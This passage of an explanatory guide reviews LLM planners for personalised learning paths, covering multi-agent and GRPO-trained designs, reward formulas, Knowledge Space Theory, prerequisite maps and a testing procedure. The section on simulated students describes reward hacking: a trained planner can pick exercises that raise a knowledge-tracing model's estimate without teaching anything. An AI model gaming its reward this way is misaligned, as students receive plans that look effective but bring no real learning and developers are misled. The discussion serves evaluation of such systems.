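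Some developers add a loop in which a tracing model predicts how much the student would gain from the retrieved exercises, and the LLM tries again if the predicted gain is small. This can improve the path, but the same tracing model cannot then be used to evaluate it, because a high score would show only that the loop worked as designed.

Lim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Learning Path Planning through Goal-Driven Learner State Modeling*, tested a simpler form of retrieval that searches with the student's profile instead of an invented exercise. It adds a keyword-matching score to a similarity score and returns the ten highest-scoring lessons. A model trained to pick among those ten matched the choice of three education experts more often than the top-ranked lesson did. Retrieval is therefore better suited to shortlisting lessons than to choosing one.

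### Several agents with separate roles

Another approach divides the planning among several prompts, each with its own role. Developers call these agents, although the same LLM may play all of them. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning Path Planning via LLMs*, built such a planner for students at risk of failing an online course. Much of the work happens before any LLM runs. A prediction model flags a student when her estimated risk of failure passes 50 per cent, a knowledge-tracing model estimates her mastery, and a recommendation algorithm shortlists 20 resources. Three agents then take over:

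- The analytics agent writes a report on the student's strengths and weaknesses.
- The planning agent chooses and orders resources from the shortlist and gives a reason for each.
- The reflection agent accepts the path or returns it with suggestions, for up to three rounds.

If the reflection agent still finds problems after the third round, the student gets the latest version anyway. The prompts also contain two teaching rules: keep the resources close to the student's usual study time, and make each one slightly harder than the last.

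Xu and colleagues tested the planner on records of 1,453 learners in six online courses. They used two formulas to score the paths, which no student followed. One measures how often difficulty rises from one resource to the next. The other measures the mismatch between the time earlier students spent on the resources and a figure based mainly on the study habits of the student the path was planned for.

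| Planner | Rising difficulty, % (higher is better) | Study-time mismatch, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the shortlist | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| One LLM | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Three agents | 61.9 | 32.1 |
| Without the analytics agent | 61.1 | 32.6 |
| Without the reflection agent | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| Without the two teaching rules | 55.5 | 53.3 |

The single LLM gave a reason for every step, yet its paths were hardly better than random ones on the first measure and worse on the second. Most of the three-agent planner's advantage came from the two teaching rules, and the analytics agent contributed almost nothing. A single LLM with the same two rules might have done nearly as well, but Xu and colleagues did not test that combination.

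The two measures also closely resemble the two rules, so the test mainly shows that the agents followed their instructions. Three increasingly difficult vector lessons of the right length would score well for Student A but bring her no closer to line equations. The difficulty score also divides the number of rises in difficulty by the number of resources, when it should divide by the number of steps between them, which is always one fewer. A perfect path of three resources therefore scores 67 per cent and a perfect path of six scores 83 per cent, which favours LLMs that write longer paths.

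Lv and colleagues give their reflection step better information. When GenAL recommends an exercise, it also predicts whether the student will get it right, and the reflection step compares that prediction with the actual answer. The reflection agent in Xu and colleagues' planner has no such outside evidence, so it can only reassess the same data. Both designs cost more than a single prompt. Xu and colleagues' planner uses about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per path, and Lv and colleagues list cost and invented content among GenAL's main limitations.

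### Training a model to plan

All these designs leave the LLM unchanged, but a developer can instead train a model, usually a small one, to plan. For their system Pxplore, Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to choose a student's next lesson from the ten that retrieval supplies. In *IB-GRPO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to write a whole path of 5, 10 or 20 concepts at once. The model's prompt contains the student's target concepts, her last 50 answers and a list of permitted concepts. Both teams trained their models in two stages.

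The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to copy good examples. Each example pairs a description of a student with a good choice for her. The model assigns a probability p to that choice, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, −log p. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.69. For a whole path, the program adds up the steps' losses.

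Good examples are hard to find. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) point out in *EVOL* that student logs record what learners did, not what they should have done. Trying every path is impractical, because 189 concepts can form about 1.2 × 10⁴⁵ different paths of 20 steps. Lim and colleagues took 300 real sessions from a learning platform, had GPT-4o summarise each student's state, and asked three experts to pick the best next lesson. Wang and colleagues used no human experts. They generated examples with a genetic algorithm and older planners trained by reinforcement learning, and used a simulated student to score the paths.

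The second stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), lets the model try plans of its own and learn from their scores:

1. The model writes several plans for the same student. Wang and colleagues used eight.
2. A scoring program gives each plan a reward, R.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of plan i is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (SD of R + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
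4. It adjusts the model to make plans with positive advantages more likely and plans with negative advantages less likely.
5. It repeats the process for other students.

Suppose the model writes four paths for Student A, with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the SD is 0.158, so the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. The training program raises the probability of the last two paths, especially the fourth. To keep each update small, Wang and colleagues limit how much changing a path's probability can improve the training objective. If the fourth path had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.128 would not improve the objective any further.

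A path's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06 would give the same advantages, so the model learns to prefer the best of four bad paths just as strongly. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed two sources of examples in the first stage, so that the model would start with varied paths to compare.

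Before comparing lessons, Pxplore's training program includes V, the estimated future value of the student's position, in each lesson's raw advantage, which is R + γV(next state) − V(current state). The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A lesson on slope can then get credit for preparing Student A for line equations, even if it meets none of her goals that day.

### Turning an educational aim into a reward

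GRPO improves whatever the reward measures, so the reward is the most important design decision in a trained planner. Lim and colleagues use an LLM to compile a list of the student's goals and motivations from her session. Each entry has a measure of success, supporting evidence, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a status of met or unmet. After a lesson, an evaluator LLM updates the list. The reward is the sum, over all entries, of weight × confidence × change in status. If a lesson changes "understand slope" from unmet to met, with a weight of 1 and a confidence of 0.8, that entry adds 0.8 to the reward.

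This takes the student's goal into account, which the measures in the multi-agent test did not. But it depends on the evaluator and on how the LLM defines success. In one of Lim and colleagues' examples, a student wants control over the course, and the evidence for this includes her request "Skip this page, teacher." Success for this motivation is measured by how often she asks to skip content or intervenes in the pace. A dull lesson that made her ask to skip more pages could therefore count as progress. The evaluator can also add goals during a session, and if it adds a goal and marks it as met in the same step, the formula gives the full reward.

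Wang and colleagues give each path four rewards:

- **Learning effect** is (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score). A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 earns 0.5.
- **Difficulty fit** compares each concept's error rate with the rate typical of high-scoring paths for students of similar ability. A concept at exactly that rate earns 1, and one that is 0.2 away earns 0.14.
- **Length** earns 1 if the path is within one step of the requested length. Otherwise the reward is negative, at −0.1 for each step beyond that margin, so a path three steps too long earns −0.2.
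- **Diversity** is higher when a path shares fewer pairs of consecutive concepts with the other paths that the model wrote for the same student.

The diversity reward helps training, because GRPO relies on differences between attempts, but it does not directly help the student. If Student A has one obviously good path, all eight attempts should produce it, but the reward favors attempts that depart from it.

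Most systems would combine the four rewards in a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing weights by comparing paths in pairs. For path i and a rival j, the program finds I, the largest margin by which i beats j on any reward. If j is better on everything, I is negative. Path i then receives a penalty of exp(−I / 0.05) for each rival, and its fitness is minus the sum of these penalties. Fitness replaces R in the advantage formula. With only two of the rewards and three paths, the results might be:

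| Path | Learning effect | Difficulty fit | Fitness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −7.52 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.003 | 0.73 |

Path 2 is worse than Path 1 on both counts and gets a heavy penalty. Path 3 gets the largest advantage, although the student would learn least from it. Wang and colleagues call learning effect the primary objective, but their formula gives all four objectives equal weight.

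### When the simulated student is wrong

Even the learning-effect reward is based on a simulated student rather than a real one. A real student cannot repeat the same week eight times, so Wang and colleagues score paths with a deep knowledge-tracing model, fitted to real logs, that simulates the student. In the usual procedure, which Bang and colleagues describe, the simulated student answers correctly if the model's estimate for the concept is above 0.5 and wrongly otherwise. The program adds the answer to the simulated student's record, the model updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats until the path ends. The reward is the rise in the model's estimates for the target concepts.

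A planner can therefore score well by choosing exercises that raise the estimate, whether or not they teach anything. Suppose the logs show that students who practised circle geometry had usually mastered line equations already. The tracing model learns this association, so a correct answer about circles raises its estimate for line equations. A planner trained on that reward may send Student A to circles, and her simulated score will go up while she learns nothing about lines. *Exploiting Cognitive Structure for Adaptive Learning* (2019), which proposed this kind of simulator, noted that the simulator has trouble representing how concepts depend on each other. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a review of recommendation systems, warns more generally that agents trained on a simulator may exploit its quirks and then perform poorly with real people.

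Adding more rewards does not necessarily solve the problem, because each extra component gives the model something new to exploit (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Using an LLM as the judge has a different weakness. According to work cited in *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), LLM judges become much less accurate as the sequences they assess get longer. A judge that works well on a plan for one lesson may therefore be unreliable on a plan for a whole term.

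A better simulated student may help. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that people did better with a chess tutor trained on a purpose-built student simulator than with one trained on GPT-5.4 playing the student. The better tutor's reward also had two extra components, so the simulator may not account for all of the difference. The experiment concerned explanations of chess moves, and nobody has shown the same result for learning paths.

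### How well the trained planners did

With simulated students, Wang and colleagues' planner had the highest learning effect in every comparison. They used records from ASSISTments and Junyi Academy and tested the planner on students whose data they had not used in training. The best competitors they ran on the same simulator were all older planners without an LLM.

| Data and path length | Wang and colleagues' planner | Best competitor on the same simulator |
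|---|---|---|
| Junyi, 5 steps | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Junyi, 10 steps | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Junyi, 20 steps | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| ASSISTments, 5 steps | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| ASSISTments, 10 steps | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| ASSISTments, 20 steps | 0.591 | 0.584 |

The Junyi gains are large, but the last row is nearly a tie. Wang and colleagues name the competitor in that row, GEPKSD, as a source of training examples, so the LLM barely improved on a planner it was trained to imitate. Their paper also lists a score of 0.57 for GenAL on Junyi at 20 steps, copied from Lv and colleagues' paper. That score is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' own results, because Lv and colleagues' version of the Junyi data had 36 concepts and theirs had 835.

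The main evidence for Pxplore is ratings by an LLM. Lim and colleagues tested it on 50 recorded sessions and measured the share of students' goals that the chosen lessons would meet. GPT-4o met 52.5 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 58.5 per cent when the prompt included the structured list of goals. Qwen3 8B met 52.5 per cent with the same list, 62.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 65.5 per cent after GRPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy experts' choices. GRPO raised the result only from 178 of 284 goals to 182 of 278, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, so the result does not show that a small trained planner would beat a current model.

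As a separate check, three human experts labelled each candidate lesson as best, acceptable or unsuitable. Pxplore's first choice matched the experts' best lesson more often than GPT-4o's did. This is better evidence than the evaluator LLM's ratings, but it doesn't show that students learned more.

Only Pxplore has been tried with real students, and the trial was very small. Lim and colleagues randomly assigned 22 undergraduates to Pxplore or to retrieval alone. Everyone took the same introductory lesson on AI, then one 15-minute lesson that their assigned system chose. The Pxplore group's average score rose from 61.8 to 90.1 per cent. This was a larger gain than the other group's, largely because the Pxplore group had started lower, and both groups finished with comparable scores.

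Students rated Pxplore's lessons 0.36 points higher for relevance and 0.18 higher for personalisation on a five-point scale. With 11 students in each group, those gaps come to four points and two points when each group's ratings are added up. Pxplore also rewrote the material to suit each student, so the planner may not be the reason for the higher ratings. A single choice of lesson is weak evidence about a whole path, where early mistakes affect everything that follows.

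### Letting code determine the permitted steps

Given a prerequisite map and a learner state, ordinary code can work out which steps are admissible without an LLM. For Students A and B, a few lines of code return vector decomposition and slope. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to produce the correct answers for scoring LLMs, so an LLM with a perfect score would only have matched the code.

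The LLM can then do what the code cannot, which is to read Student A's message about her test on Friday, rank slope above decomposition, and explain why. If the LLM names a step that is not on the list, the code rejects it. No one has yet tested whether this arrangement makes the advice more useful or helps students learn more.

Choosing the best order for a whole path is harder than listing the next steps. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) shows that the problem is computationally hard in general, even in a simplified model of learning, although some kinds of map are easier. For plans of limited size, a solver (a program that searches for the best combination under fixed rules) can often find the best order and prove that no other order is better.

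*KnowPlan* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to plan university degrees. An LLM turns the student's request into a list of courses and preferences but never writes the timetable. If it cannot match part of the request to a real course, the system can ask the student what she meant. The solver then applies the aims in a fixed order: meet every requirement, finish the degree as early as possible, limit workload and risk, and satisfy preferences. A preference can therefore decide between two valid plans but cannot override a requirement.

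An independent program checked the plans produced for 1,000 synthetic requests, with no real students involved. An LLM working alone met every hard requirement in 73.5 per cent of cases, while the solver did so in all of them. A solver using only the requirements scored 0.746 for fit with the student's preferences, barely above the LLM's 0.736, while the full system scored 0.868. The result on requirements is stronger evidence, because the fit score reflects the same kind of utility that the full system is designed to maximise.

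Code produces bad plans when its inputs are wrong. If the map lacks the arrow from slope to line equations, the code will offer Student A line equations too early, and a check against the same map won't catch the error. Cao and colleagues avoided this in their tests by checking plans against a map that people had verified. Code will also hold Student C back from vectors as long as her estimate is wrong. But anyone can rerun the calculation and find the estimate or arrow responsible, which is much harder when an LLM has made the choice.

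On present evidence, the best starting point for a school that already has a reliable map is to use code, with an LLM to rank and explain. Training a planner makes sense only for an organisation with plenty of student records and a way to test the reward against real learning.

| Design | Data needed | Cost | Auditability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | A description of the student | One LLM call per plan | Low: the stated reasons may not be the real ones | A plausible plan with invented or badly ordered material |
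| Write an exercise, then retrieve | An exercise bank and a learner state | One or more LLM calls, plus a search | Medium: staff can inspect the description and the match | An exercise with similar wording that practises the wrong skill |
| Several agents | A learner state, a shortlist of resources and often a concept map | About 20,000 tokens per path in Xu and colleagues' planner | Medium: each agent leaves a written record, but no proof of its reasons | Agents approve each other's mistakes |
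| Trained planner | Many student records, example plans and a reward | High to train, lower to run with a small model | Low: staff can inspect the reward but not the reasons for a choice | High reward without real learning |
| Code for permitted steps, LLM to rank and explain | A verified prerequisite map and a learner state | Little computing, but staff time to maintain the map | High for the permitted steps, lower for the ranking | A wrong map or estimate, applied consistently |

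## Checking the plan against the curriculum

A path is valid if all its items exist in the curriculum and each one comes after its prerequisites. A school can check this without judging whether the path suits the student. Checking that the items exist takes only a lookup in the catalogue. Checking the order means confirming, at each step, that the student would already have covered the item's prerequisites. This second check is formally based on Knowledge Space Theory, Doignon and Falmagne's account of readiness to learn.

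### Knowledge states and the outer fringe

*Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes a student by her knowledge state, the exact set of items she has mastered. An item is a type of problem, such as writing the equation of a line from its slope and one point, rather than a single question. A knowledge state is more detailed than a score on an admissions test such as the SAT, since two students with the same score may have mastered quite different things.

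Prerequisites rule out most sets of tasks. Suppose a curriculum has five tasks. Task a needs nothing, b and c each need a, d needs both b and c, and e needs d. Five tasks can form 32 sets, but only seven of them satisfy the prerequisites.

| Knowledge state | Outer fringe |
|---|---|
| Nothing mastered | a |
| a | b, c |
| a, b | c |
| a, c | b |
| a, b, c | d |
| a, b, c, d | e |
| All five | Nothing left |

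The seven states make up the knowledge space. The outer fringe of a state K is the set of unmastered items that can each be added to K to form another possible state. A student who has mastered only a can therefore go on to b or c, but not to d, because a and d alone do not form a possible state. When every prerequisite is compulsory, as here, the outer fringe is exactly the set of admissible next steps.

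The theory also covers alternative prerequisites, which an ordinary map of arrows cannot show. If either b or c were enough preparation for d, a student who had mastered a and b could learn either c or d next. If the map had arrows to d from both b and c, she would have to learn c first, even though she was already prepared for d.

An estimated learner state can be impossible under the curriculum's prerequisites. With a mastery threshold of 0.95, a student whose estimates are 0.93 for b and 0.96 for d appears to have mastered d without its prerequisite, b. Either one of the estimates or the prerequisite arrow between b and d is wrong, and a planner should flag the conflict before planning from that record.

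The best evidence that the outer fringe predicts what real students can learn comes from ALEKS, a commercial tutoring system built on the theory, which lets students choose their next item from the fringe. In elementary school maths, Doignon and Falmagne report a median success rate of 93 per cent over 1.9 million attempts to learn a chosen item. Falmagne co-founded the company behind ALEKS. The figure shows that students can usually learn fringe items, but it doesn't show that they would have failed at others, because there was no comparison group of students who tried items outside their fringe.

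### Scoring a list of next steps

Suppose an LLM has to list the next steps for the student who has mastered a. The correct list is b and c, and the LLM answers b and d. Five common measures compare the lists:

- **Precision** is the share of recommended tasks that are admissible, here 1 of 2, or 0.5.
- **Recall** is the share of admissible tasks that the LLM recommended, also 0.5.
- **F1** combines the two. It is twice the number of shared tasks divided by the combined length of the lists, or 2/4 = 0.5.
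- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of shared tasks divided by the number of different tasks on either list. The lists share b and contain b, c and d between them, so it is 1/3.
- **Exact match** requires identical lists, so this answer fails.

Low precision is usually the more serious fault, because it sends students to work they are not ready for. Leaving out c does harm only if c is the step the student's goal requires. Exact match does not distinguish between these faults, so an LLM that answered only b would also fail, although its advice was sound. Precision is the measure to use for a planner that shows students one step at a time.

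Testers also need a rule for students who have finished everything. The correct list is then empty, so an empty answer should get full marks and any recommendation should fail.

### Six models with and without a map

Peter Steiner and Jan Hochweber used these measures in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* to test six LLMs in September 2026. They took four small domains from a Swiss secondary-school project on linear functions. Each domain had four to seven tasks, and together they had 50 knowledge states. Every model answered for every state under four prompt conditions, with the tasks listed in two orders, for a total of 2,400 responses.

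| Information in the prompt | Exact match, % | Precision, % | Recall, % | Exact match on Slope, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions only | 61.3 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| Descriptions, with an instruction to reconstruct the prerequisites first | 62.8 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 25.8 |
| Descriptions and the correct prerequisites | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Descriptions and all possible knowledge states | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

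Supplying the prerequisites raised exact accuracy by 33.5 percentage points over asking the models to work them out. Asking the models to work them out raised accuracy by only 1.5 points over giving descriptions alone, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.2 to 6.3. The first two rows slightly overstate accuracy because they include students who had finished, for whom all the models correctly recommended nothing. Without those cases, accuracy from descriptions alone falls from 61.3 to 58.0 per cent.

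Without a map, slope was the hardest of the four domains, and reconstructing the prerequisites made the results worse. Once the prompt contained the correct prerequisites, almost every answer was right, so the models could apply the rules but had lacked information about which rules this curriculum followed.

The models' own order may still have been reasonable in some cases. Steiner and Hochweber point out that some prerequisites come from the mathematics and others from the sequence a school has chosen. An LLM cannot find a school's sequence in a task description, and a teacher from another school might not guess it either. Teachers were not given the same descriptions in this test, so the low scores do not separate bad reasoning from legitimate disagreement. Newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol may reason better, but they will not know a local sequence unless someone supplies it.

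The ranking of the models also changed with the prompt. Each percentage below comes from 100 responses.

| Exact match, % | Descriptions only | Reconstructed prerequisites | Prerequisites supplied | All states supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 61 | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 | 63 | 95 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
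| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62 | 59 | 100 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5 was clearly the best without a map but came fourth when the prompt listed the prerequisites. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from last to joint first. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest overall score when models reconstructed the prerequisites, but it had the highest score on Slope, with only 8 of 22 answers correct. A buyer should therefore test models on the prompt and topics the product will use. Even a score of 100 out of 100 doesn't guarantee that a model is free of errors, since a model with a true error rate of 3 per cent would achieve it about one time in twenty.

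The recommendations were the same under both task orders in 85.25 per cent of 1,200 pairs. The rest may have differed because of the order or because an LLM's answers to the same prompt often vary. Steiner and Hochweber never sent an identical prompt twice, so they cannot separate the two causes. Matching recommendations may also both be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

Most of the inconsistency came from prompts without a map. When two lists differ, at least one must be wrong, and only 33 of the 1,200 answers to prompts with a correct map were wrong. So at least 144 of the 177 disagreements came from the other two conditions, and they make up at least 24 per cent of the pairs in those conditions. A student using a planner with no map could often get different next steps from the same record.

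### What code can do, and what remains for the LLM

Steiner and Hochweber point out that code can compute the admissible set exactly, as it did for Students A and B. In the five-task example, the code returns tasks b and c for the student who has mastered only task a.

The calculation stays quick on a large curriculum because the program doesn't have to list the possible states. That matters for a subject like beginning algebra, where Doignon and Falmagne count up to 650 items and many millions of states. The order of the tasks doesn't affect the result. With the same prerequisites in their prompts, the LLMs got 22 of 600 answers wrong, and 15 of those errors came from Claude Sonnet 5. It therefore makes sense to use code for this step, as long as the program also accounts for any alternative prerequisites.

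Steiner and Hochweber did not score the tasks left to the LLM, such as ranking the admissible steps and explaining the choice. They also warn that a model can pick a correct step but give a poor reason for it.

A map seems to help less with choosing a teaching move than with finding admissible steps. In *EduGraph*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a map of the Chinese school curriculum and tested it on 500 decisions about primary-school maths students. The models had to choose, for instance, between reviewing a prerequisite, setting a similar problem and asking a diagnostic question. They already had each student's history, and adding the map and a structured learner state raised agreement with the reference choices by 2.7 percentage points for six large models and 8.8 points for three small ones. A panel of LLMs proposed the reference choices and two teachers confirmed them, so the gains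 do not show that students would learn more.

In one case, the student's target was missing from the map, and the prompt contained related curriculum material instead. The LLM sent the student back to a prerequisite, whereas the reference choice was to ask a diagnostic question. A planner that cannot find an item in its map should report the gap, because otherwise it may assign remedial work without evidence that the student needs it.

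### Where the map comes from

Maps are traditionally built by questioning expert teachers. In a procedure described by Doignon and Falmagne, teachers consider two items at a time and judge whether a student who has just failed the first is practically certain to fail the second. Five items produce 20 such questions and 650 items produce more than 420,000, but the program can infer most answers from earlier ones. If failing a means failing b, and failing b means failing d, the program can skip the question of whether failing a means failing d.

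Teachers answer questions about pairs of items fairly well but are less reliable on larger combinations, such as whether a student who failed two particular items would also fail a third. The ALEKS team estimated the answers about larger combinations from student records. In maps of several hundred items, this removed 99 per cent of the impossible knowledge states that the teachers' answers had allowed.

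Student records can also expose mistakes in the teachers' answers. In *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure*, Cosyn and Thiéry (2000) warned that procedures based on expert answers are very sensitive to an expert's errors, and that an expert's map may differ greatly from how students' knowledge is actually organised. They proposed building a first map from expert answers, then correcting it with many students' assessment results.

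A school can also start from a published map, but the map's arrows may not be strict prerequisites. Learning Commons' *learning progressions*, for example, link the Common Core maths standards that many American states use. One arrow runs from interpreting products in third grade to multiplying larger numbers in fourth. It means that learning the earlier standard makes success on the later one more likely, and the documentation expressly does not require full mastery first. A planner that treated these arrows as strict prerequisites would hold back students who were ready to move on.

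The level of detail in a curriculum map also limits which parts of a plan can be checked against it. The textbook-level map that Liu and colleagues built can show that mathematics and physics come before theoretical mechanics, but it is too coarse to show whether a student needs slope before line equations.

### How accurate LLM-built maps are

Building a map by hand takes so long that many developers now ask an LLM to draft it. These drafts range from useful to poor, and studies measure their accuracy in different ways.

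In *Capture-Calibrate-Coach*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to extract prerequisites from the materials of a university computing course and compared them with three experts' annotations. The F1 score was 70.2 per cent with instructions alone and 76.2 per cent with examples. If precision and recall were about equal, even the better score means that roughly a quarter of the proposed prerequisites were wrong and a quarter of the real ones were missing. Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs can reliably automate the extraction. This conclusion seems too generous for a planner that will use each prerequisite to admit or exclude students, and their advice that instructors review the output is more convincing.

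Jin and colleagues report a much better figure for their map. LLMs proposed its 4,882 prerequisites, and code rejected loops and links to items that did not exist. In a sample audit, 93.2 per cent of the prerequisites were correct (95 per cent interval 90.1 to 95.3). However, three LLMs labelled the sample before two teachers confirmed the labels, and teachers may accept a plausible label more readily than they would have proposed it themselves. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the two teachers would have agreed if they had labelled the sample independently.

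The audit checked only the prerequisite links already in the map. A fifth of the map's 5,269 concepts have none, ranging from 2.7 per cent in maths to 39.5 per cent in history. Jin and colleagues caution that a missing link does not prove that there is no prerequisite, but code treats it as if it did, so it would offer any unlinked concept to a complete beginner. A precision score reflects wrong links, which hold students back, but not missing ones, which let students start a concept too early.

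The map may also include concepts that have no teaching material. Only 71.9 per cent of the concepts link to a textbook chapter, and the audit confirmed 61.0 per cent of the links it sampled, leaving many of the others undecided. Checking that material exists therefore requires finding the actual lesson or exercise.

In *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (2026), experts rated 63.8 per cent of the links in an LLM-built map of a database course as fully correct and 7.4 per cent as invalid, with the rest in between. An LLM judge gave the maps for two courses the same overall score of 4 out of 5, but the experts' averages were 3.25 and 4.75, so a developer who relied on the judge would not have known which map needed work.

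Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, asked 13 models to list the prerequisites of 3,196 job skills from a European taxonomy. They scored the lists by how closely the wording resembled the experts' lists. All the models scored between 0.81 and 0.83, but even a high score doesn't show that the prerequisites are correct, because a measure of text similarity does not reliably detect a missing or reversed prerequisite.

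### When teachers order topics differently

Some disagreements about a map have no right answer. Jin and colleagues compared textbooks from different Chinese publishers and found that 15.9 per cent of concept pairs taught in the same grade appeared in opposite orders. The rate was 14.7 per cent in maths and below 1 per cent in physics and chemistry. Among concepts that several publishers taught, 29.4 per cent first appeared in different grades. The concepts in many of these pairs may not depend on each other, so the figures measure how much freedom teachers have in ordering concepts rather than how often they dispute a prerequisite.

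Textbook order also provides a rough check on an LLM-built map. In maths, the arrows in Jin and colleagues' map matched textbook order in 88.7 per cent of comparable cases, but in integrated science they matched in only 51.0 per cent, about what random pairs would give. A developer could use the map as a first draft in maths, but would need to check the direction of the arrows much more closely in science.

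People disagree about prerequisites even when researchers ask them directly. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two doctoral students who labelled prerequisites in language technology for *R-VGAE* (2020) reached 0.63. The annotators for *TutorialBank* (2018) reached slightly below 0.36, which is "fair" agreement on the scale that paper uses. An LLM that disagrees with one expert may therefore agree with another.

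When annotators disagreed about a prerequisite, *R-VGAE* kept the arrow if either had marked it, which made sense for a tool that showed users everything they might need to know first. In a planner, the same rule would turn one person's opinion into a requirement for every student. It is safer to enforce only the prerequisites that teachers agree on and use the school's preferred order to choose among the steps those prerequisites allow. Student A would then have to learn slope before line equations, but her goal could override the school's preference for teaching slope before vector decomposition.

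### How errors add up over a path

Small error rates matter more in a long path. If each step is valid with probability p, and errors are independent, a path of t steps is entirely valid with probability pᵗ. At 98 per cent per step, a 20-step path is entirely valid with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

| Valid steps | 5-step path | 10-step path | 20-step path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
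| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for path length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step is correct with probability p, the longest path with a probability s of containing no error is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For an even chance, that is 34 steps at 98 per cent accuracy and 69 at 99 per cent. An improvement that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore double the length of path a planner can handle.

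Errors in real paths are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster in certain topics, as they did in Slope when the models had no map. Suppose nine students in ten get perfect paths, while the tenth studies a topic where a fifth of all steps are invalid. On average, 98 per cent of steps are still valid, but 90 per cent of the 20-step paths are valid, compared with 67 per cent if errors were independent. Nearly every student in the remaining tenth gets an invalid path.

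One error can also make others more likely. Sinha and colleagues assigned numbers to a list of words and asked LLMs to keep a running total as new words arrived. The models made more mistakes on later turns when the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected. The test involved addition rather than learning paths, but it suggests that an older model writing a long plan in one go could do worse than the formula predicts.

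The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. A planner that updates the learner state after each exercise may recover when a student struggles, and one that checks each step with code can replace an invalid step before the student sees it. Neither would correct errors in the map. The longest chain in Jin and colleagues' map has 11 arrows, and at 93.2 per cent precision the chance that all 11 are correct is 46 per cent, again assuming independence.

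Testers must decide whether a misplaced task also invalidates later tasks that depend on it. In the path a, b, d, c, e, task d comes too early because it requires c. If testers assume that the student learns d anyway, one step in five is invalid. If they assume that she cannot, e is invalid too because it requires d. Either rule is defensible, but scores under different rules are not comparable.

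### A test procedure

A school or vendor can run most of this test with a short program and a few days of teachers' time. Model calls are cheap at this scale. For example, Steiner and Hochweber's whole experiment cost about $35.

1. Fix one version of the catalogue and the map. Use code to find loops, links to missing items, concepts with no prerequisites and concepts with no lesson or exercise.
2. Ask two teachers, working separately and without seeing any LLM's labels, to judge about 200 arrows. Ask them also about pairs of related items that have no arrow, because that is how missing prerequisites come to light. Mark the arrows they disagree on as preferences.
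3. Choose the knowledge states to test. Use all of them for a small topic and a random sample for a large one. Include students who have mastered nothing and students who have finished, but report the finished students separately.
4. Compute the outer fringe of each state with code. Then run the planner with the prompt it will use in the product, not a tidier one written for the test.
5. Send each prompt several times unchanged, and several times with the items in a different order. If the answers vary as much with a fixed order as with a changed one, randomness is the main cause. If changing the order adds variation, the order matters too.
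6. Report precision, recall and exact match for each topic. Count an answer as wrong if it names an item outside the catalogue or if the product could not read it.
7. Generate complete paths of the length students will get, and let code check every step. Report the share of paths with no errors and where the first error usually falls. For 95 per cent of 20-step paths to be valid, about 99.7 per cent of steps must be, assuming independent errors. Showing this with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,200 independent steps without a single failure.
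8. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or map changes.
9. After launch, check the map against students' results. If many students who have mastered all the listed prerequisites still fail an item, the map may lack an arrow. To find unnecessary arrows, give a few questions on an item to a random sample of students who have not mastered one of its prerequisites. If most of them succeed, that prerequisite is probably not needed.

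## Checking that the plan fits the student

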